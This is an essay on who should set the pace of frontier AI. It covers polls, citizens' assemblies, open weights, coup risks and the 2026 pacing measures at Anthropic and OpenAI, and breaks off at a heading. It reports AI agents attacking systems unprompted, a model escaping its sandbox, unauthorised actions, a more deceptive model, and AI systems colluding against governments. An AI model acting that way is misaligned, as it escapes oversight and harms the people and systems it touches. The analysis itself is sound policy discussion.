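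Both organisations favour restrictions, and the wording of a question can shift the answers, but no plausible rewording would turn 5% into a majority. The 64% combines people who would accept superintelligence if it were proven safe with people who never would, and those groups would disagree as soon as somebody claimed to have the proof.

In October 2025 the same institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that the work can be done safely and controllably. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

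The first condition concerns skill and the second legitimacy, so even a team with a perfect safety record would need public support. The statement defines neither condition. If public support means a majority in every country, one small country could keep the prohibition in place forever. If it means a majority of humanity, people in India and China would have more than a third of the votes. This vagueness matters less because the prohibition would stay in force while people argued about how to measure support. The bigger weakness is that signatures do not oblige any company to stop.

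The political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) argues in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* for a global citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, that could make the decision. Its members would be ordinary people, usually picked by lottery in such assemblies, who hear from experts, discuss the question and make recommendations. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants to make assemblies part of international AI governance, and in July 2026 it published recommendations for the next UN dialogue on the subject.

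Voters have little reason to study AI, but members of an assembly have more, because one member out of 100 may well persuade the others. In a global assembly of 100, though, each member would represent about 80 million people, and most countries would have no member.

A citizens' assembly's power depends on what governments do with its advice. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a chairwoman recommended legalising abortion. The government held a referendum the next year, and 66% of voters agreed. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate assembly "without filter", but his government weakened or dropped many of them. If an assembly told AI companies to slow down, governments would probably weaken or drop that recommendation too, unless the countries where those companies operate had agreed beforehand to enforce it.

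American voters already have some power over the data centres that AI runs in. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states considered 41 local ballot measures to restrict data centre construction, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents of the data centres mentioned electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

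These complaints are mostly about having a data centre nearby, so the results are weak evidence of what voters think about superintelligence. The effect on AI is also uncertain because a company can try another town. Suppose it approaches 20 towns, and each independently has a 90% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Local votes can make data centres slower and more expensive to build, but towns can't set the pace of AI unless their state or national government acts.

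### When AI can change voters' minds

Waiting for public support makes sense only if people's opinions are more or less their own. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A company that wanted permission to build a superintelligence could therefore use its existing models to win people over. Honest persuasion is a normal part of democracy, but this company might also run the assistant that voters ask for advice.

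Secret persuasion seems much weaker than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after a single openly persuasive conversation.

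The larger effect could decide a close vote. Suppose 52% of voters oppose superintelligence, and a tenth of the electorate has one conversation with an AI that argues for it. If votes move as much as opinions did in the experiment, opposition falls by about 2.1 points, to 49.9%. But the effect might fade before election day, and many people would refuse to have the conversation.

*AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) suggests that citizens could also use AI agents, to check whether politicians' claims match the evidence and their past statements. If both sides have equally good AI, some of the persuasion may cancel out. That is less likely if a few companies with a stake in the result run all the best models, so fair participation depends partly on who has access to them.

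If Kulveit and colleagues are right about gradual disempowerment, a vote held before companies build superintelligence would matter much more than one held afterwards.

### From open source to plural AI

Cascio first argued for wider access in reply to Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who wanted an international authority to control AI and nanotechnology much as governments control nuclear weapons. *Open the Future* (Cascio, 2004) argues that restrictions would drive the work into secret laboratories and that people who wanted to do harm would get the technology anyway. The knowledge that helps attackers also helps defenders, and Cascio expected far more people to want to defend. When anyone can read a program's code, a few people may use it to write viruses, but many others will find and fix the flaws.

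One of his examples was a network of American air monitors for detecting germs released by terrorists. He suggested sending their data to millions of home computers, which together could identify an attack faster than a few government machines. In his 2007 talk, published by IEET, he added the example of the worldwide response to SARS, saying that open information had made the epidemic easier to manage.

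Cascio's comparison with software only partly fits today's open-weight models. A programmer can notice a mistake by reading code, but a model's weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can find mistakes by reading them. Outsiders can still test an open model thoroughly and study how it works inside. Software users install security patches to protect themselves, but someone who has downloaded a model to attack others has no reason to replace it with a safer one.

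The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam makes the current version of the case in *Two AI Futures to Choose From*. He argues for plural AI, meaning many models in many people's hands, over a "singleton", a single superintelligence built by the most trustworthy people, "who also happened to get there first". The singleton is close to the original plan for Friendly AI. Naam thinks history is evidence against it, because plural societies have lasted and have done the most for people's freedom and well-being, while too much power in too few hands caused some of the worst catastrophes of the twentieth century.

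In the interview *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) says that broad access is the best way to give defenders the tools to secure their own systems. He would like people to have AIs from different makers check one another. He thinks several competing companies with closed models are already much safer than one, and that open-weight models add to that safety.

The leading AI companies are in real competition for now. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, puts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within a few months of one another, but calls the situation precarious, particularly if there is an intelligence explosion. Cotra also gives a reason to doubt that AIs will check each other. If the American and Chinese armed forces both rely on AI systems that were trained in similar ways, both systems may have bad goals and cooperate against both governments.

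Access can also mean different things. *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive warned in August against leaving AI under the control of a handful of companies or people. OpenAI released two open-weight models in 2025 but keeps its most powerful models closed. Customers can use the closed models only as long as OpenAI lets them, so this kind of access spreads the benefits of AI more than it spreads power.

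### The vulnerable world

Bostrom made the main argument against wide access in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, for beneficial inventions, or grey, for mixed ones. A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. Physicists in the 1930s did not know whether nuclear weapons would be hard to build. The weapons turned out to need rare materials and large factories, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could hardly have banned glass, metal and electricity, and sooner or later somebody would have destroyed a city.

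Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it is governed. At present, states cannot reliably stop individuals from secretly doing something terrible, and no institution can reliably make all states cooperate. Human motives also vary so much that a few people would use a civilisation-destroying technology even at the cost of their own lives. Bostrom claimed only that nobody could reasonably be confident that the hypothesis was false.

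A small calculation shows why the number of people with access matters so much. Suppose an AI model lets anyone who has it make a devastating weapon. The table gives the chance that at least one person with access would do so:

| People with access | If one in a million would | If one in 100 million would |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 63% | 1% |
| 1 billion | Almost certain | Almost certain |

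Among a billion users, some will almost certainly have even extremely rare motives. The calculation leaves out defence, which is central to Cascio's and Naam's case, and defence is faster against some weapons than others. A company can send a software fix around the world in hours, although many users will be slow to install it. Vaccines take longer to develop. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain approved the first fully tested vaccine that December. An outbreak that starts with 100 cases and doubles every three days would reach about 100 million cases in 60 days.

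AI could lead to harm that nobody intends. In *Possible Futures*, Borretti (2026) imagines an official, government-funded laboratory that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. AI speeds up its work and lets it run many experiments in parallel, which gives a virus more chances to escape. Keeping models away from terrorists would not prevent this, because the laboratory would have access under almost any rules.

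It is hard to say how close AI is to being this dangerous. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This is somewhat reassuring about amateurs, but the models in the trial are now well over a year old, and a trained biologist might get more out of them.

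Bostrom's remedies show why Naam finds the cure as frightening as the disease. One is policing good enough to stop almost any individual before they do harm. To illustrate what that might take, Bostrom described a society in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while AI watches for suspicious behaviour and alerts human officers. He recognised that a government could use such a system to oppress people.

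Naam puts the burden of proof on those who want central control, because fears of runaway AI rest largely on thought experiments, while tyranny has a long history. He would change his mind if he believed that a model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. But a black ball requires only a person using a model, not a model acting by itself. The evidence that would change his mind might also come too late. A company can release a closed model's weights later, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. But a dictatorship with superintelligent police might be just as permanent, so caution alone isn't enough to decide which mistake to risk.

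### Open, with something left out

The Chinese company Moonshot tried a compromise with its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, whose weights it published in November 2026. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to make the model less useful to criminals. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above the previous model's 33%.

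So the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over the older model. This is unsurprising, since someone who understands software well can work out a lot about how to break it. The filter also had little effect on the model's appeal. In early December the model led the open-weight models on one independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

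Filtering may work better for biology, where a dangerous recipe depends more on specific facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts related to biological weapons from a model's training data. The model did about as well as before on other subjects and was hard to retrain on the missing material. But it could still use dangerous information that someone supplied, for example by pasting in a scientific paper. Filtering is therefore worth doing before any open release, but it can't be the only defence against people who already know what to look for.

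A company can also release a new model first to the people who maintain software for hospitals and banks, and to everyone else once those maintainers have had time to fix that software. This gives defenders the head start that Cascio and Naam want for them. But someone has to decide who counts as a defender, and critics of technocracy will want to know who makes that decision.

### Fewer than 25 people

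Restricting access leaves the danger that whoever has the AI will use it to take power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) lists three main risk factors: exclusive access to powerful AI, AI workers loyal only to an institution's leader, and secret loyalties built into AI systems. A coup normally needs many soldiers and officials to go along with it, but a leader with enough obedient AI would not need them. Davidson and colleagues compare this with the more familiar fear that a superhuman AI will seize power for itself. The main difference is that here the AI seizes power for the small group that controls it.

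In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, nonplus (2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate appeared on LessWrong and in the November 26, 2026, newsletter of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.

The figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend, so it is not the overall chance of this happening. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that both assumptions hold would put the overall chance at about 11.5%, plus whatever chance they give to a similar outcome without them. The figure also excludes a future in which a party of a few thousand people permanently rules everyone else, which most of humanity would hardly find better.

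Most of the risk comes from routes that involve a head of government. In one of the two largest, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. In the other, the elected leader of a democracy teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8%, mainly because the company's own government can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it.

The estimate relies almost entirely on one person's judgement. nonplus describes the ranges as wide and the method as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a question into parts can show where people disagree, but it can't make up for missing data. Suppose a route to power needs three things to happen, with chances of 50%, 40% and 50%, which gives 10% overall. Someone who puts each chance 20 percentage points higher gets 29%, and someone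 who puts each 20 points lower gets less than 2%, though all three estimates might sound reasonable in conversation.

The ranking of the routes may be more useful than the 23%, because anyone can check the comparison behind it. Unlike companies, governments already have armies, police and regulatory power. This is a reason to worry about Hughes's suggestion that only governments should own the most powerful AI, since it would remove some rivals of a leader who wanted to seize power.

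It also weakens the case for open weights as a protection against tyranny. Suppose a government and its citizens have the same model, but the government has a million chips to run it on and a citizen has one. The government can run about a million times as many copies and connect them to weapons and surveillance systems. Open models would still help citizens organise, get honest information and notice when something is wrong, but they would not make the two sides equal.

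Davidson and colleagues suggest setting rules for how leaders may legitimately use AI, enforcing those rules with technical measures, and giving several groups enough power to prevent a coup. Those groups could include a legislature, the courts and independent inspectors. Far fewer people would then hold dangerous capabilities than if anyone could download them, but no leader would be the only one to have them. A parliament with its own AI experts and computing power could examine the instructions given to a president's AI systems. It would need to have both before it had any reason to suspect a coup, and to get them from a supplier that the president could not shut off.

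## How much have AI companies been able to steer?

Few parliaments have their own AI experts or computing power, so a handful of companies make most of the decisions about how to build powerful AI. Some founders of both OpenAI and Anthropic thought that careful people should be among the first to build it, so the histories of the two companies are a fair test of whether insiders can shape the outcome.

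### OpenAI's board

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. In its 2018 charter, it said its main duty was to humanity. It also promised to stop competing with any careful project with good values that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified.

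On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and many of them had shares to sell in a planned deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

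A law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI concluded that the directors acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because they were concerned about safety or the speed of development. The crisis was therefore not a direct test of whether a board can stop dangerous research. But a board that tried to would face the same problem, because the people who build the models can move to another company that has chips and money.

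### Amodei's plan

After leaving OpenAI, Dario Amodei founded Anthropic with several former colleagues in 2021. In 2025 he compared AI to a bus that people can steer but not stop. By September 2026 he also wanted to slow AI down, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons.

The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned than this one, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

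Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying them to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers now have something to study. He thought even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to improve alignment.

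He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access to the company, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify them.

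Anthropic committed itself to the first step and called on governments to require it of everyone else.

Amodei (2026) argued in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that a company could make a difference because the risk of disaster from AI depends on what its builders and their societies do, rather than being fixed. He thought the right choices could make the risk very small. Anthropic's part was to start a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy its safety practices because good researchers and customers prefer companies that have them. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic for a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

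Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible. That is a bad trade if, as Mowshowitz believes, even the best current safety practices are far from good enough.

The November essay also announced what Anthropic was doing by itself:

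- It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. It would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then.
- It moved more than 100 technical staff from work on making models more capable to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.
- As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make later models more capable.

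No law requires any of this, so Anthropic can also change its mind.

### Two or three days

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how much time these measures would gain, using the AI Futures Project's computer model of how AI speeds up AI research. In the model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

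The estimate is so low because Anthropic delays one training run while the rest of its research continues. Suppose the next model would make the company's research 6% faster than the current one does. If its researchers have to use the current model for another 42 days, they lose 42 × 0.06, or about two and a half days of progress.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay may be substantial for sales, since customers will wait longer for the new model. But if Anthropic loses only a few days of research, it gives up little of its lead in the race he is worried about.

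The 14-day wait would matter more if Anthropic applied it to every new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same computer model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. It also tests the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to impose on every frontier lab.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
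|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait after each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
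| 60- to 90-day wait after each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

During each wait, researchers keep using the best model they already have, which is only slightly worse than the new one. If a company finishes a new model every 60 days and waits 60 days to use it, its researchers are always one model behind but never stop working. The total delay can still be longer than a single wait, because slower research delays every later model.

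The mathematician Olle Häggström compared the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to a suggestion that the driver slow down to 50. After the second essay, Häggström (2026) revised that speed to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He wants the driver to stop. He assumed for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of ability. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, and even this overstates the delay, because research continues during each wait.

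All the figures in the table come from the same computer model, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The figures also depend on how much AI helps with research. If Naam is right that people overestimate AI's usefulness in real work, holding a new AI model back for two weeks would slow researchers down even less.

None of the figures measures what Anthropic does with the time. It delayed pretraining mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Six more weeks of security work before there is a more dangerous model to steal could help a lot, even if superintelligence arrives on almost the same date. But outsiders can't tell from the announcement alone whether the delay is real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have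 spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway.

### Pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI stopped more of its work than Anthropic did, though under more pressure. On August 18, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a sealed testing environment.

Anthropic also paused some training that summer. It moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these were good first steps, but that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off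 decisions.

In September Altman told his staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that such an agreement might be hard to reach. OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. This shortage gave it a business reason to use less computing power for research, which makes it harder to tell how much it would sacrifice for safety.

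Later that month OpenAI stopped training again. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the pause lasted from September 20 to October 1 and began after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to pause again as AI developed. When training resumed, its frontier runs had no live internet access, and OpenAI could cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

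On September 28 OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a nearly finished model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model was more persistent at finishing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was also more deceptive. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

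This is better evidence of steering than the promises in a charter, because the company tested a product, disliked the result and gave up a planned release. But the pause in September lasted only eleven days, and OpenAI alone decided when its safeguards were good enough to resume. Anthropic, its main rival, was slowing down around the same time, so OpenAI risked less by stopping than it would have if Anthropic had not slowed down.

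### Who should set the pace?

Dave Karpf, who studies politics and technology, thinks Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is sincere but shouldn't be the one to decide. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone selling shares to the public. Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, since they would force rivals to adopt practices it already has, and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. He would prefer regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission to use their existing powers and hold AI companies liable for harm.

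But by November Amodei also wanted rules that would hurt Anthropic. He proposed letting the government block a model's release, and even its training or use inside the company, if the model poses an unacceptable risk to the public. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with every AI law. Lifland expects a lot of disagreement about which models to block, but thinks giving the government that power would be better than trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

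The waiting period is the clearest example of the gap between what Anthropic will do alone and what it would accept for everyone. Amodei thinks 60 to 90 days is a reasonable start for a law that applies to every frontier lab, but Anthropic adopted 14 days. If the longer period is right for safety, the difference is roughly how much safety Anthropic forgoes while its rivals are free to use their models at once.

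Anthropic's lobbying gives some support to Karpf's suspicion. In October *Politico* published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would have let the government block a model only if it convinced a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged that the bill would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than no bill. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei wrote that any federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Critics may have helped to change the company's position.

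### Evaluators with a desk

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the law requires them to. Without legal force, he says, the arrangement will look more like the energy company Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved its misleading accounts. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf worries that evaluators who sit beside its staff, have the same skills and earn a fifth as much will eventually apply for those jobs, and may not want to offend a future employer.

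In October six people from METR began working inside Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

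METR has published findings that its hosts might not have welcomed, such as its doubts about Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which an evaluator hoping for a job might have preferred to leave out. But readers may be unable to check a report's central conclusion, as happened when Anthropic redacted parts of METR's study of the company's speed-up. A bank supervisor who finds something alarming can ask a regulator to order the bank to stop, whereas METR can only publish its findings, and Anthropic can end its access.

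The spread of these arrangements is some evidence for the Race to the Top. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September, and OpenAI made its agreements about two months later. But OpenAI had just disclosed a series of embarrassing incidents, and the White House had called for similar steps, so OpenAI might have done the same without Anthropic's example.

### Researchers who left

Evaluators inside a company learn a lot from its employees, so it matters whether employees feel free to talk to them. On October 9 OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information.

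The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and answered that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

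Outsiders can't settle this without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. Companies do have secrets to protect, including security flaws that would help an attacker. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, employees who can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe will probably talk to evaluators less.

Others left by choice. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 8, 2026), Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave all the frontier labs.

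Amodei's theory implies nearly the opposite advice, because his Race to the Top depends on careful researchers joining the most responsible company and telling the others why. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, another reader defended Anthropic's strategy with invented odds. Suppose Anthropic's leaders see an 80% chance of a good outcome if they build superintelligence quickly, but only 60% if a rival does. On those odds, stopping alone would make the world less safe. But every lab can make the same argument, which weakens it. If each company's leaders believe they are 20 percentage points safer than the others, they will all keep going, though most of them will be wrong.

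A single resignation changes little, since the company can hire someone else who may worry less. The threat of a mass departure can have more effect. In 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave because they wanted their chief executive back and their shares to keep their value, and the board gave in within days. Safety researchers are a much smaller group, so to have similar influence they would need many of the engineers who train the models to leave with them.

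Employees of several labs have tried to act together without leaving, by signing an open letter that asks for the means to control the pace of frontier AI development. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reported that the signatories included Jain at OpenAI and Amodei, Clark and Kaplan at Anthropic. Some of them help run Anthropic, so they evidently don't think they already have enough power to slow down.

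### Governments and investors

The largest sudden change to Anthropic's plans in 2026 came from the US Commerce Department, which used export controls on June 12 to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not offer them again until July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) points out that an executive order from the same month disclaims any licensing requirement, but in practice companies now seem to need something like a licence.

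A government can therefore stop a frontier lab from selling its best products much faster than the lab's critics can. But the administration did this without a public standard that companies could prepare for or voters could judge. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about its framework for testing models. An elected government has a better claim than a company to make such decisions, but voters can't hold it to account for reasons it keeps secret.

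The White House has also not decided to slow AI down. In September President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and would stay there. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from the same month, advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry, according to Amodei. Labs are not legally required to follow it.

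Investors also have power over AI companies, though it is less visible. Anthropic sold its first public shares on November 19 and raised $81 billion, the largest such sale on record. It announced the training delay eleven days later, and its shares rose 15.9% that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Shares rise for many reasons, so one day's gain doesn't prove that investors liked the delay, but they clearly did not punish the company for it.

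A long pause would be harder to afford. Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue, so the company has to keep growing to pay for them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. This legal form protects directors who choose safety over profit, but only shareholders, not the people a dangerous model might harm, can sue directors who choose badly.

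### What needs more than one company

If Anthropic were three months ahead of every rival and stopped developing AI for good, another company would match its best model in about three months. A company that stops can therefore delay the frontier by roughly its lead at most, unless its decision persuades others to stop too. The delay might be a little longer if rivals had been learning from Anthropic's models, but Anthropic would also lose whatever influence it has over how rivals build theirs.

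If every American company stopped, the pause could last only as long as America's lead over China, which Amodei puts at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. That is close to the year or two he thinks would greatly reduce the risk, but no company can arrange a joint pause alone. Agreements between rivals to produce less can be illegal under competition law, which is one reason he wants the government to help.

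In one of several proposals for what the companies might agree on, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers promise not to exceed common limits until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He would base these limits partly on perplexity, a measure closely related to pretraining loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help but see ways to cheat. For example, a model that can never write the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet it would have infinite perplexity on ordinary English because it would assign zero probability to words such as "zebra". Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. Companies could also keep inventing better algorithms without using them, then advance suddenly when the limit ended or somebody broke it.

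*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of computing power that companies use for research to make AI more capable. Each company would regularly disclose how it divides its computing power, and an independent auditor would check. In the paper's example, a company uses 64% for that research and 4% for other research, such as safety. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year, more than a hundred times the delay that Lifland expects from Anthropic's six weeks. They don't think a year would be enough to prevent disaster, and would use it to negotiate something more lasting.

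Another approach is to make each company show outside auditors that a model is safe before using it. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. Nobody yet knows how to prove that a very capable model is safe, so auditors would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them to approve. Westover fears that companies would carry on much as before, with official approval. A cap on computing power would be less exposed to this pressure, because auditors can count chips without agreeing on whether a model is safe.

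Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead, and so would require China's agreement. Fudan University's analysis of an earlier Anthropic proposal also concluded that any meaningful pause would need both countries, but described the proposal as part of a strategy to strengthen the company's market position. In September Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to share information about the dangers of AI, and the two countries took steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents, but neither government agreed to slow down.

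## If control is out of reach, what can influence achieve?

Without an agreement between the United States and China, nobody seems able to stop AI for long. Many people who accept this still think they can affect how it turns out. In April 2025 Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." He called progress in the underlying technology "inexorable", but he thought people could do a lot of good by changing the order in which they build things, the uses they choose and how they introduce AI to society.

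The comparison to driving a bus is a little too comforting. A bus has one driver, while several companies and at least two governments are trying to steer AI, and they don't agree on where to go. Unlike a bus driver, they also can't see right away what effect their steering has had.

### Optimism, fear and normal technology

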